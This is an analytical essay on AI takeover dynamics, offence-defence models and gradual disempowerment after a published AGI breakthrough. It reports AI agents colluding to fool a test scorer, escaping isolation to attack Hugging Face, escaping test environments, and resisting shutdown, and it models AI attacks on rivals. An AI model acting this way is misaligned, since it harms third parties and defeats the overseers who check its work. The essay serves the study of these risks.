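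The leader also has limited time. A rival four weeks behind will have the leader's present abilities in four weeks. The leader will have advanced further by then, but a rival strong enough to protect itself may not need to catch up completely. To become the only power, the leader has to use its advantage before its rivals can protect themselves.

### Would there be anything left to seize?

Byrnes argues that the leading AI would find plenty of unexploited opportunities, which he calls "free energy", a term he takes from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. They include profitable businesses that nobody has started, chips that nobody has hacked, secured or bid up in price, and people whom nobody has yet manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. A market with no opportunities for a clever investor might have many for a superintelligence.

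Byrnes adds that an AI could use the power it gains to gain more. The first AI to steal some chips could run more copies of itself and use those copies to steal more chips, improve itself, or hold back its competitors. A small early lead could then grow even if the second AI had the same design.

According to Byrnes, Christiano replies that earlier AIs could already have used these opportunities. If thousands of companies have capable, well-behaved AIs, those AIs will have repaired weak software, started the profitable businesses and pushed up the price of spare chips. A slightly better AI that arrives later would have to compete with them for what is left, so it couldn't grow explosively.

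Byrnes thinks this would work only if progress were far more gradual than he expects. Even if mediocre AGIs had been in use everywhere for five years, a superintelligence could still outbid or crush them. He thinks adding intermediate stages wouldn't help, because at least one step would still be large enough for a newcomer to overpower everyone else.

The number of steps matters more than this suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is a million times as capable as the AI in use when the breakthrough comes. If developers cover that distance in three equal steps, each multiplies capability by 100, compared with about 16 for five steps and 2 for twenty. Byrnes is probably right if there are three steps, and perhaps if there are five, but Christiano's reply is much stronger if there are twenty. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about the speed of takeoff. If Greenblatt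 is right that early versions of the new method would be inefficient, there would be more steps.

One developer is also less likely to pull ahead if several take each step at about the same time. If ten of them get a hundredfold improvement in the same week, they all start looking for the same opportunities, and none gets them all. Publication would make this more likely. Byrnes considers a stronger version, a ban on keeping AI secret, and doesn't think it would help, because it would make takeoff even faster and nobody could enforce it on a small group that put the last pieces together with a few chips. Whoever finished first would still have a head start, and if its AI could steal chips within hours, a rival that finished a few days later might be too late.

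### How many powers would remain

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race against time to ask whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future, which they call the polarity problem. The AIs in the model act on their own, seek power and can improve themselves, and a successful attack permanently disables a rival. The model is about what would happen if such AIs existed, and most developers expect a less harsh world.

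The first AI needs a time T for takeoff, which here ends when the AI is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence. It then needs a time A to prepare and carry out its attack. The second AI starts its takeoff later, after a lag L, and needs a time D to put up a defence. The attack is ready at T + A, and the defence at L + T + D. Only one AI is left if the attack comes first, which happens when

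A < L + D

Takeoff takes the same time, T, for both AIs, so T cancels out. The result depends only on the lag between them and on how long attack and defence take.

If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10, the second AI survives as long as it lags the first by less than 20 days. If the attack takes 6 days instead of 30, the second AI loses even when both start on the same day. Publication can therefore allow several powers to survive by shortening the lag, but only if defence is quicker than attack.

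Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate with ranges. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, and only a few days' uncertainty about each, one AI would almost certainly remain. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The results vary this much because a plan in the model either works completely or fails completely.

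Computer security offers a rough guide to whether attack or defence is faster. When both sides make only a small effort, the attacker has the advantage, because if each side finds one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker's will still be open. A defender who can find nearly all the flaws may do better than the attacker. The lag between the leader and other developers is likely to be shorter when more developers are working on AGI, because some will be close behind. It is likely to be longer when capability comes in unpredictable jumps.

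### When a leader would attack

An AI that could attack might decide against it. In the next version of the model, it compares what it expects from attacking with what it expects from leaving the other AI alone. It attacks if

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

where p is its estimate of its chance of winning. Suppose it values winning at 100 and peace at 60. If a failed attack leaves it with 50, it attacks whenever p is above 20%. If a failed attack would cost it everything, so that failing is worth 0, it attacks only when p is above 60%. And if failing is no worse than peace, it has nothing to lose and attacks at any chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

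An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead behaves more cautiously. It might know that the top two are six months apart and still think it equally likely to be first or second. An attack is then less likely to work, and a hidden leader may be about to attack it, so defence becomes more attractive. After publication, the owner of a big cluster could guess how far other big companies had got, but it couldn't count the small groups working on rented chips. In this model, that uncertainty would make an attack less likely.

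Having more rivals also discourages an attack, because the leader has to defeat all of them to become the only power. If it has a 90% chance against each, and the results are independent, it has a 35% chance of defeating ten and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of defeating a hundred. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks.

But after a publication, the results might not be independent. If a hundred developers built their AIs from the same paper and code, the AIs could share a flaw, and a single attack might work on all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that greater variety among AIs could make it harder for one to disable all its rivals. A published method would add many competitors but perhaps not much variety, so the number of developers could be a poor guide to how many would survive.

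The model also leaves out bargaining, which decides the ending in the AI Futures Project's story. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this choice by arguing that the weaker AI gains nothing from making concessions, since the stronger one could take them and attack anyway. In the story, the AIs solve this problem first by depending on one another and later by building Consensus-1 to enforce their deal. If real AIs could make such commitments, several might survive even when one could win a fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein agree that bargaining would favour this outcome, which they prefer because they think several superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one, depending on how much the AIs fight.

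### What publication changes

A laboratory that publishes its method gives up its lead in knowledge, but the company with the most chips keeps that advantage, along with its private data and experienced engineers. If the inventors are a small university group, publication may even create a leader, because the biggest companies can now use an idea they didn't have.

If a published method let someone with 1,000 graphics cards train a dangerous AI in a month, a company with a million cards could try a thousand versions of the same training run in that time. The company would learn which version works best, while the small developer would learn only whether its one version works. The company would probably be ahead after a month, even if both had read the paper on the same day.

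The polarity model can include this if the two AIs have different takeoff times, a change that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest but don't work out. Let T₁ be the leader's takeoff time and T₂ its rival's. One AI is left if

A < L + (T₂ − T₁) + D

In the earlier example, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. If publication cut the lag L to zero and both AIs needed the same time for takeoff, both would survive. But if the richer developer's AI needs 30 days for takeoff and its rival's needs 90, the richer developer's AI gains a 60-day lead and wins.

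In the scenarios, countries that obtain stolen or leaked models still eventually fall behind the United States. In "Multipolar world", China uses stolen models to catch up by June 2027. But it has trouble running them efficiently on its own hardware, and within a year it falls behind again because it lacks infrastructure and practical know-how. In the AI Futures Project's story, the countries that download Agent-4 know that America will eventually pull ahead because of its compute. These outcomes are assumptions, but they fit the record of open-weight developers so far.

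Compute helps the big developers most when a lot of work remains after publication, because they can run more experiments and small groups fall behind. But if that work takes years, capability is probably growing slowly enough that a lead of a month or two gives little advantage, and followers have time to protect themselves. If almost no work remains, as Byrnes expects, a thousand extra training runs may not matter, and a small group could finish first by luck. Capability might also double every week in that case, so a lead of a few days could be enough to win. Publication therefore probably makes a single permanent winner less likely in a slow takeoff, but in a very fast one it may affect who wins more than whether anyone does.

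Byrnes thinks developers could deliberately slow a takeoff only if one group was far ahead and kept its algorithm secret. That group could then use its lead to test the AI in small steps, which he expects would gain months at best. After publication, no group could count on those months, because any competitor might already be running the same experiment.

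## Would many AIs keep one another in check, or is one dangerous system enough?

If a published method leaves several developers with powerful AIs, people might be safer than under a single superintelligence, because each AI would have to take the others into account. But publication could also give a dangerous AI to someone who would otherwise never have had one. A lot depends on whether good AIs would try to stop a bad one and whether they could succeed.

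### The case for many AIs

If there is only one superintelligence and its aims are wrong, or the people who control it turn out to be tyrants, nobody is strong enough to correct the mistake. Even a well-meaning central authority would probably need strict surveillance to stop others from building a rival, and its successors would inherit that surveillance. If several owners have AIs of similar strength, each can expose the others' mistakes and resist an attempt to seize power.

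Engineers already build some secure software on a similar principle. In seL4, the core of an operating system, each component can reach only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission to use, so a hacker who takes over one component doesn't get the rest. The developers proved this isolation mathematically, and systems built on seL4 withstood attackers in a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But seL4's components limit one another because engineers designed them to, and nobody would have designed a world of rival AIs that way.

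Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue for having several superintelligences rather than one. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If only one survives, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be on people's side.

Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on how many aligned AIs people need as allies. If each of 100 AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 98% chance that at least five are, but only about a 0.2% chance that at least 20 are. A hundred AIs are therefore much safer than one if five allies can protect people, but if people need 20, a single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned is the better gamble.

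Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could have influence even if most AIs were not aligned, just as small states gain influence by joining coalitions. If two AIs were evenly matched, human help might decide which one won. People would also have more reason to trust one AI's advice if another AI of unrelated design had checked it, since the two would be less likely to collude.

Their main worry about a world of many AIs is a long war between the AIs, which could kill human bystanders even if many of the AIs were friendly. They concede that if such wars are likely enough, a single gamble on one AI could be safer, and they call their preference for several AIs tentative.

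### How likely is at least one failure?

In the earlier example, each of a hundred developers had a 1% chance of building a misaligned AGI, so there was a 63% chance that at least one would. To bring the overall chance down to 1%, each developer would need to cut its own chance to about 0.01%. With 10,000 developers, which is fewer than Byrnes expects, each would need to cut it to one in a million. Nobody knows how to test an AI well enough to confirm a chance that small.

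This calculation assumes that the developers' failures are independent, which is unlikely if they all start from the same paper. In the extreme case, the only risk is a 1% chance that the published method has a hidden flaw that makes every AI built with it dangerous. The chance of at least one dangerous AI is then 1%, however many developers use the method.

That looks much better than 63%. But if the flaw exists, all hundred AIs are dangerous and no safe one is left to stop them. With independent failures, a dangerous AI would almost always face more than 90 safe ones. So anyone who relies on AIs to check one another needs the failures to be fairly independent, even though independence makes at least one failure far more likely.

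A real method would probably fall in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method is hard to make safe, in which case each developer has a 10% chance of failing, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. Each developer still has a 1% chance of failing overall. With a hundred developers, there is about a 10% chance that at least one fails. If the method is hard to make safe, about ten of them would fail.

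Developers wouldn't all finish on the same day either, so an early failure could warn the others. Suppose each of a hundred developers has a 10% chance of a serious failure, and one failure in ten is a catastrophe that nobody can undo. If they learn nothing from one another, the chance of a catastrophe is again 63%. If the first failure makes everyone stop until they have fixed the problem, a catastrophe happens only if that first failure is one, and the risk falls to about 10%.

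Real developers don't reliably learn from incidents. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing misused one of the company's internal systems to contact one another and reach the internet. According to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?*, this caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff then fixed the flaw, cleared the agents' messages and let the tests resume. OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers had not understood the wider implications. The agents soon found another way to communicate, and in July hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

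OpenAI then slowed some of its research, so the second warning had more effect than the first. But OpenAI is a single company with access to all its own records. After a breakthrough is published, hundreds of rivals would have to learn from one another's failures, and many would prefer to hide theirs. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, isn't sure there will be another warning before it is too late, because she expects AI to keep advancing extremely fast.

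### Why good AIs might not stop a bad one

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful, well-behaved AIs would often fail to protect people from a bad one. Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and those AIs may lack the resources they need. They might also have to prevent anyone from creating a bad AI. He doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough.

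In a comment on another of Byrnes's posts, Max Ra lists advantages that an out-of-control AI would have over a good one. The out-of-control AI could steal resources, deceive people and institutions, and cause wars or pandemics. It also wouldn't have to wait for different groups of people to agree on a plan.

The case for defensive AI starts from the offence–defence balance, which can vary with the kind of attack and the pair of opponents. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) ask whether AIs that do what their owners intend could protect the world from an AI strong enough to take it over. The table summarises their estimates, which they describe as speculative.

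| Area | Who has the advantage now | How defensive AI could help | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Attackers, strongly | Detect outbreaks and develop countermeasures faster | Whether detection can keep up, and whether people would accept the countermeasures |
| Computer security | Attackers, moderately | Prove that software is secure, repair flaws and notice unusual activity | Whether proofs work for large systems, and how soon people adopt them |
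| Persuasion of the public | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Check claims and detect manipulation | Whether the truth tends to win |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Advise people and warn them about manipulation | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Improve surveillance, speed up responses and strengthen infrastructure | How much defenders can cover, and whether new weapons appear |
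| The economy | Uncertain | Occupy the markets that a bad AI would need for income | Whether AIs with a large share of the economy would collude |

Computer security is more hopeful than biology because defenders can, in principle, find and repair most of a program's flaws before anyone exploits them. The idea about the economy resembles Christiano's argument that earlier AIs would leave a newcomer few opportunities to grow. For both to work, companies and governments would have to install the defences and start using the good AIs before the bad one appeared, and a sudden breakthrough that everyone could use at once might not leave them enough time.

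Several imperfect safeguards can add up to a good defence. If a dangerous AI has to get past three independent safeguards, and each fails 10% of the time, it gets past all three only 0.1% of the time. otto.barten and Martin illustrate this with a fictional AI that passes its developer's safety tests although it aims to control the network it runs on. It quietly copies itself to other systems, but monitoring tools detect odd patterns in its activity, and people shut it down before it can do serious harm.

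That story ends well partly because the AI has to get past every safeguard. An attacker that can choose among several kinds of attack has a much better chance. If defenders have a 95% chance of holding out in each of the table's six areas, and the results are independent, they have only a 74% chance of holding out in all of them. If defeat in any one area is enough for a takeover, a government that wanted to rely on defensive AI would have to work hardest on its weakest area, which on these estimates is biology.

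The defenders' chances also depend on how strong the bad AI is when it acts. An AI might gather influence for years and attack only when it is almost sure to win, but otto.barten and Martin think some would act much earlier. They quote Toby Ord's point that a model expecting its developer to replace it within months may have to attack as soon as it has any chance of success. Such an attack would be easier to defeat, and would serve as a warning if people survived it.

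### Law and trust

A defensive AI that does what its owner intends has to obey the law, because its owner is liable for its actions, but an out-of-control AI could break into computers and use stolen money to hire people. If the out-of-control AI found a legal way to gain power, the defensive AI might have no right to stop it.

Lawful behaviour has advantages too. A defensive AI could have open access to money, staff and official channels, help from the authorities and some public credibility. Governments could also give certain defensive AIs the powers of a police force, an army or a security service. A police AI might then be allowed to stop a lawbreaking AI on someone's computer without the owner's permission, which a private security company's AI could not do. But its powers would probably end at the border, and a published method would be in use in many countries.

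People would still need a reason to trust the defensive AI. The more power they give it, the more certain they have to be that it is aligned, and an aligned AI may be hard to distinguish from a misaligned one that is waiting for a chance to do harm. People may therefore limit an aligned AI so much that it can't respond in time. The limits are reasonable, since a misaligned defensive AI would already have the access it needed to do great harm.

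Defensive work can also alarm rivals. An AI that searches other people's systems for flaws to report does much of the same early work as an attacker. If other countries conclude that an attack is coming, they may prepare their own. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

The forum post *You don’t understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that people who want to prevent catastrophes put too much effort into speeding up defensive technology without taking the risks seriously. It says they put too little into political institutions that build alliances, investigate risks and neutralise threats. This objection has some force even if the technology works well, because a defensive AI can't decide which countries will let it operate.

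Byrnes thinks only extreme measures may be enough: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on a friendly AI that its owners can't correct or switch off, or building an enormous defence system after an AI catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to take these measures, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use AI aggressively and because even a small mistake in carrying them out could be disastrous.

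Ordinary defences may work better than he expects if progress is gradual and the first dangerous AIs are weak. His pessimism is easier to defend if takeoff is abrupt, as he predicts, because there might be no time to put defences in place.

### Obedient AIs with reckless owners

Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that even if every AI obeyed its owner, some owners might use theirs to attack. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because such an AI is probably easier to build than one with good values of its own, and because people who run AI projects like power. If many people own AGIs that can improve themselves, he asks, how long will it be until one owner tells their AGI to hide, become more capable and take over?

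Herd thinks the first owner to attack would probably win. An AI working in secret could keep improving until it had a plan that would succeed, while the more peaceful owners waited. He compares this to a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody gets a later chance to punish the attacker. Even an owner who wanted peace would have a reason to strike first.

Nuclear powers have avoided this outcome so far, but there are only nine of them. They also expect an enemy to be able to strike back, whereas a successful AI attack might leave the victim unable to retaliate.

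The danger grows with time, just as it grows with the number of owners. If each of five owners has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, and their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one attack over ten years is about 40%. This fits Herd's view that people might survive a handful of superintelligences for a while, but not indefinitely.

His argument depends on the kind of conflict that advanced AI makes possible. In a footnote, he summarises a related argument by Eli Tyre that the danger is greatest when either the attacker or the more intelligent side has the advantage, and someone can prepare an attack cheaply or quietly. An attacker could choose whichever method met these conditions. But striking first would be much less attractive if other AIs could detect the preparations or the victim could still retaliate.

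According to Herd, Byrnes concentrates on misaligned AIs that attack early and without restraint, for example by setting off a nuclear war. Herd thinks this is less likely because he expects technical methods for keeping AIs obedient to work in most cases. He worries more about reckless people who own obedient AIs. Safety research is less able to solve that problem, since a more obedient AI would also be more useful to a reckless owner.

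Herd hopes that the first groups to control AGI will see the danger in time, announce a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept it. Their AGIs would then enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Researchers call an action that stops others from building dangerous AI a pivotal act. Herd admits that this one could fail or lead to a nuclear war, and that the people in charge may not have the nerve to try it.

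A reader replying to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people use "pivotal act" both for taking control of the world forever and for preventing any AGI from doing so in the foreseeable future. Preventing a takeover might be much easier. After a publication, however, even this could mean watching everyone who had enough chips to use the method. Herd mentions universal surveillance by a coalition of AGIs as one possibility, perhaps with encryption to protect privacy. If the encryption didn't work, people would live under much of the central control that a world of many AIs was supposed to avoid. Even without an attack, they could gradually lose influence to AIs that obeyed every order.

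### What AI agents did in July 2026

Until recently, there was little evidence about whether AIs would stop one another or join forces. The attack on Hugging Face provides some, though the situation was peculiar. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test whose designers had accidentally included tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

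*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Two of the investigators are on the staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is at Redwood Research.

Of 533 agents that had been on the unauthorised message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They thought it would help the group cheat, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, sometimes under considerable pressure from agents acting as recruiters.

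Few agents objected. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed to one that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. They also praised an agent that vetoed a plan to trick people into helping, though the same agent had earlier found a way into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the case, says that three agents considered warning a human and that METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

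The agents did check one another in some ways. They developed rules that let one agent ask others to wait or veto a plan, and some signed their messages cryptographically so that nobody could impersonate them. In one case, an agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing a shared file. In another, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal. But these rules mostly served the group's own project, and AIs that keep one another in check don't necessarily protect anyone outside the group.

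So an AI may recognise another AI's bad behaviour and still not resist or report it. The incident is much weaker evidence about AIs with rival owners, because all these agents belonged to one company and most of the activity came from a single unreleased model. Many also had the same aim, so they could all gain from a general way to cheat. An AI that a competitor had trained to catch attackers would have no such reason to join them.

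The 90% figure also doesn't describe AI agents in general. Most of the agents in the test never found the message board, and those that did were often already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI also limited the investigation to certain dates and questions, and the investigators couldn't run new tests on the main model involved. They had no mandate to ask whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

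In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reported hacking incidents of their own, according to The Indian Express. In May, before the July attack, METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in a study to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed models and private information. Some of the agents escaped from test environments or tried to cover their tracks, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. These incidents suggest that failures at different companies may have common causes, and so may not be independent even before everyone adopts one published method. The incidents don't show that AIs from different companies would work together.

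### When AI investigates AI

The investigators also had to rely on AI. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to go through about 1,300 transcripts, which contained as much text as roughly 10,000 novels. They did much of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

Some of the AI analysts were too lenient. One did not clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, concludes that using AI to defend against AI has now fallen short in a real-world test.

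That conclusion is too broad. The AI analysts read records after the attack, so the case is weak evidence about whether a defensive AI could have stopped it. They also did work that people could not have done by hand in the time available. Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have detected it. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks this will probably change.

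The case is better evidence against choosing an investigator closely related to the suspects. Readers of the report asked whether the team could have used Anthropic's Claude, or an open-weight model whose inner workings outsiders can study. A model from another company would be less likely to share the suspects' habits of reasoning. Such models exist today because companies still train their AIs somewhat differently. They could become harder to find if every developer switched to the same published method.

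## Could people lose power even if every AI obeyed its owner?

People could lose their influence even if every AI obeyed its owner, because competition could push owners to hand over more and more decisions to their AIs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this could happen while people are still numerous, rich and legally in charge.

### One firm

Suppose a firm makes machine parts to order. For each order, its staff spend eight hours working out a design and a price, and a manager spends two hours checking them. A rival starts using AI to produce the design and price in six minutes, but keeps the manager's check. Its quotes now go out after about two hours instead of ten and cost much less to prepare. The first firm loses customers until it does the same.

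At this stage people still direct the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such a team might do better than people working without AI even if it relies on the AI so heavily that the team's work no longer reflects what people value.

The manager's check still takes two hours, but that is now 95% of the total time, up from a fifth. Dropping the check would once have cut the total from ten hours to eight, but now it would cut it from about two hours to six minutes. The rival drops it for small orders and later for all of them, and the first firm has to follow or shrink.

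Dropping the check can also be a sensible decision. If the check costs $100 per order and catches one mistake in every 100 orders that would cost the firm $5,000, it saves the firm only $50 per order. If each mistake also costs outsiders $10,000, the check saves $150 per order in total, so a law requiring it would do some good. But if the AI improves until it makes one mistake in 1,000 orders, the check saves only $15 per order, and even a careful regulator would have little reason to require it.

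The slowest steps are now the bigger decisions, such as which suppliers to use and products to develop, so managers hand those over too. After some years, nobody at the firm knows enough to question the AI's plans. The owners can still tell it to do something else, and it will obey. But they need its advice to know what to ask for, and any order that slows the firm down loses them customers.

### A state and an army

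The same could happen in governments. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how officials could come to see human deliberation as a harmful delay and delegate more to AI. People would then lose the skills they need to challenge the results. A parliament might still vote on every budget, but choose between options that an AI drew up from forecasts no member could check. If it insisted on slower debates, the country might fall behind its rivals in trade or defence.

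Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a "flash war" in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and retaliate automatically if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have orders to retaliate and the faulty system gives them false information, so the result is the same. Keeping a person in charge of the decision helps only if that person has time to think, another source of information and permission to refuse.

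### Three accounts

Critch's main story, the "production web", begins with researchers publishing a new algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing companies use it to build software that manages other companies, and firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. People get plenty of cheap goods, so they can't show a court that the firms have harmed them. By the time people realise that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms eventually use up resources that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

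Critch tells the story in several ways. Either managers or engineers lose their jobs first. Banks automate or fall behind, and countries with strict rules relax them or become less important. The ending stays the same, and he calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it doesn't depend on who takes which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler tries to catch up. Stopping one company, or making one AI safe, might therefore change very little.

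But someone has to receive the profits in this story. An obedient, fully automated firm could trade as fast as any other and pay its profits to shareholders, who also need drinking water. In Critch's story, training gives the firms opaque real objectives that only roughly match what their owners intended. The story therefore shows how competition could make slightly misaligned AI much more dangerous, but it is less convincing if every AI does exactly what its owner wants.

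In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety uses evolution to explain how people could lose control to AIs. Natural selection needs only three conditions: AIs differ from one another, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. Hendrycks expects AIs with weaker limits to spread further because they have more options. For example, an AI that must only avoid getting caught breaking the law can do more than one that must obey it. He calls such traits selfish because they help an AI spread at people's expense, even if the AI doesn't intend this.

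A type of AI with a small advantage can become the majority over many generations. Suppose one AI in 1,000 has a weaker limit, and this type leaves 1% more copies than the others in each generation. After 1,000 generations, it makes up about 95% of all AIs. That takes 19 years if developers replace their AIs weekly, but six weeks if AIs produce a new version of themselves every hour.

Hendrycks expects the successful AIs to deceive people and resist being switched off, so they would not stay obedient for long. But selection can also favour obedience, as it has in the thousands of years that people have bred dogs. Customers would select for obedient AIs too if they could recognise and reject disobedience. His argument is stronger for traits that buyers can't see and for harms that fall on someone else.

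*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the account that depends least on disobedient AI. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. People influence institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers, who might refuse an order. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of the economy's output, and consumer spending about 70%.

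If AI did the work and staffed the security forces, and taxes on its profits funded the government, institutions would have much less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Culture also depends on people, so an idea that ruins the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them. But an idea that AIs kept spreading could survive even if it did people great harm.

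Institutions could also fail to correct one another. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence governments and public opinion, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. If governments then taxed those companies and shared out the money, people would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain comfortable while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford basic necessities.

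### What publication adds

Hendrycks begins with an optimistic story that he considers highly improbable. A company called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that others have little reason to develop their own. Its researchers are trustworthy and can decide how nearly all advanced AIs behave. If OpenMind had published the algorithm, thousands of other people would have made those decisions too.

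One careful firm also makes less difference in a crowded market. If one of three equal firms keeps human review, a third of the market still has it, compared with a third of one percent if there are 300 equal firms. No firm can rely on a long technical lead to make up for slower decisions, because the others have the same method.

Publication could also leave less time to respond. Suppose firms that keep people in charge hold half of a market and grow by 5% a year, while fully automated firms hold the other half and grow by 10%. After ten years, the firms with people in charge would still have 39% of the market. If powerful AI raised the two growth rates to 50% and 100%, they would have only 5%. Voters and courts might manage to respond in the first case but would have to act far more quickly in the second.

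But publication would also give people more choice. Customers could leave a company whose AI served them badly, and a trade union or a small town could run its own AI. People would depend less on one company than if OpenMind had kept the breakthrough secret. Having more choice would help most where people could use their AI to bargain together, and least where they had to compete with one another on speed and price.

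### Who would own everything?

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, objects that people might stop earning wages but would still own the machines, so the income from AI would go to shareholders. Competition wouldn't force owners to let an AI keep the money, since they can tell it to earn as much as possible without supervision and still collect the profit. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax them.

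The critic therefore expects power to end up with a small number of people. The critic guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a good argument against the claim that all people would lose control, but most people could still be permanently powerless even if a few hundred shareholders were not.

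David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that ownership is enough to keep power. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he compares today's owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats had land and political connections, but most of the new wealth went to others. Kings kept their titles but became figureheads. The comparison works well for people who own houses or ordinary businesses, but less well for the owners of AI companies, because they would own the new source of wealth.

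*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for what AI agents do, notes that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners show that voters can have influence without working, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day and want pensions to continue. A government that needed hardly anyone's work would have less to lose by ignoring the public, and AI surveillance could help it stop protests before they grew.

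A lot depends on how people without wages get their income. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that if it came from government payments, he expects many would become full-time activists lobbying for a bigger share for their group. The critic suggests giving everyone money once and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. For example, $200,000 invested at 5% would pay $10,000 a year without a new political decision each time. A government that no longer feared its citizens could still take the investments back, but it would have to seize property rather than just cut a payment.

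### Would there still be work for people?

Economists have a reason to think people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. It is called comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain if each concentrates on what it gives up least to do. Suppose an AI can write either 10 reports or 10 letters with an hour of computing, while a person can write either 1 report or 5 letters in an hour. The AI gives up one report for each letter, but the person gives up only a fifth of a report, so it makes sense for the person to write letters.

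This doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an AI writes ten letters an hour and a person writes five, the most the person can earn depends on the price of computing. At $0.50 an hour, the AI can write a letter for 5 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 25 cents an hour. If computing is so scarce that an hour costs $100, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. A method that gets more work out of each chip would lower that limit, unless demand for computing rose enough to make up for it.

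Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this risk with a simplified model in which wages rise at first, while people still do the tasks that AI can't, and then collapse shortly before AI takes over the last of those tasks. If the model is right, good wages in the early years wouldn't show that people were safe.

### Could people see it coming and stop it?

A slow loss of power gives people time to notice it, and obedient AI could help them respond. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* asks why the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would let competition strip them of power. An honest AI could warn these leaders, and since there are only a few dozen of them and they deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to reach an agreement. They could also use millions of AIs to research any remaining problems with alignment.

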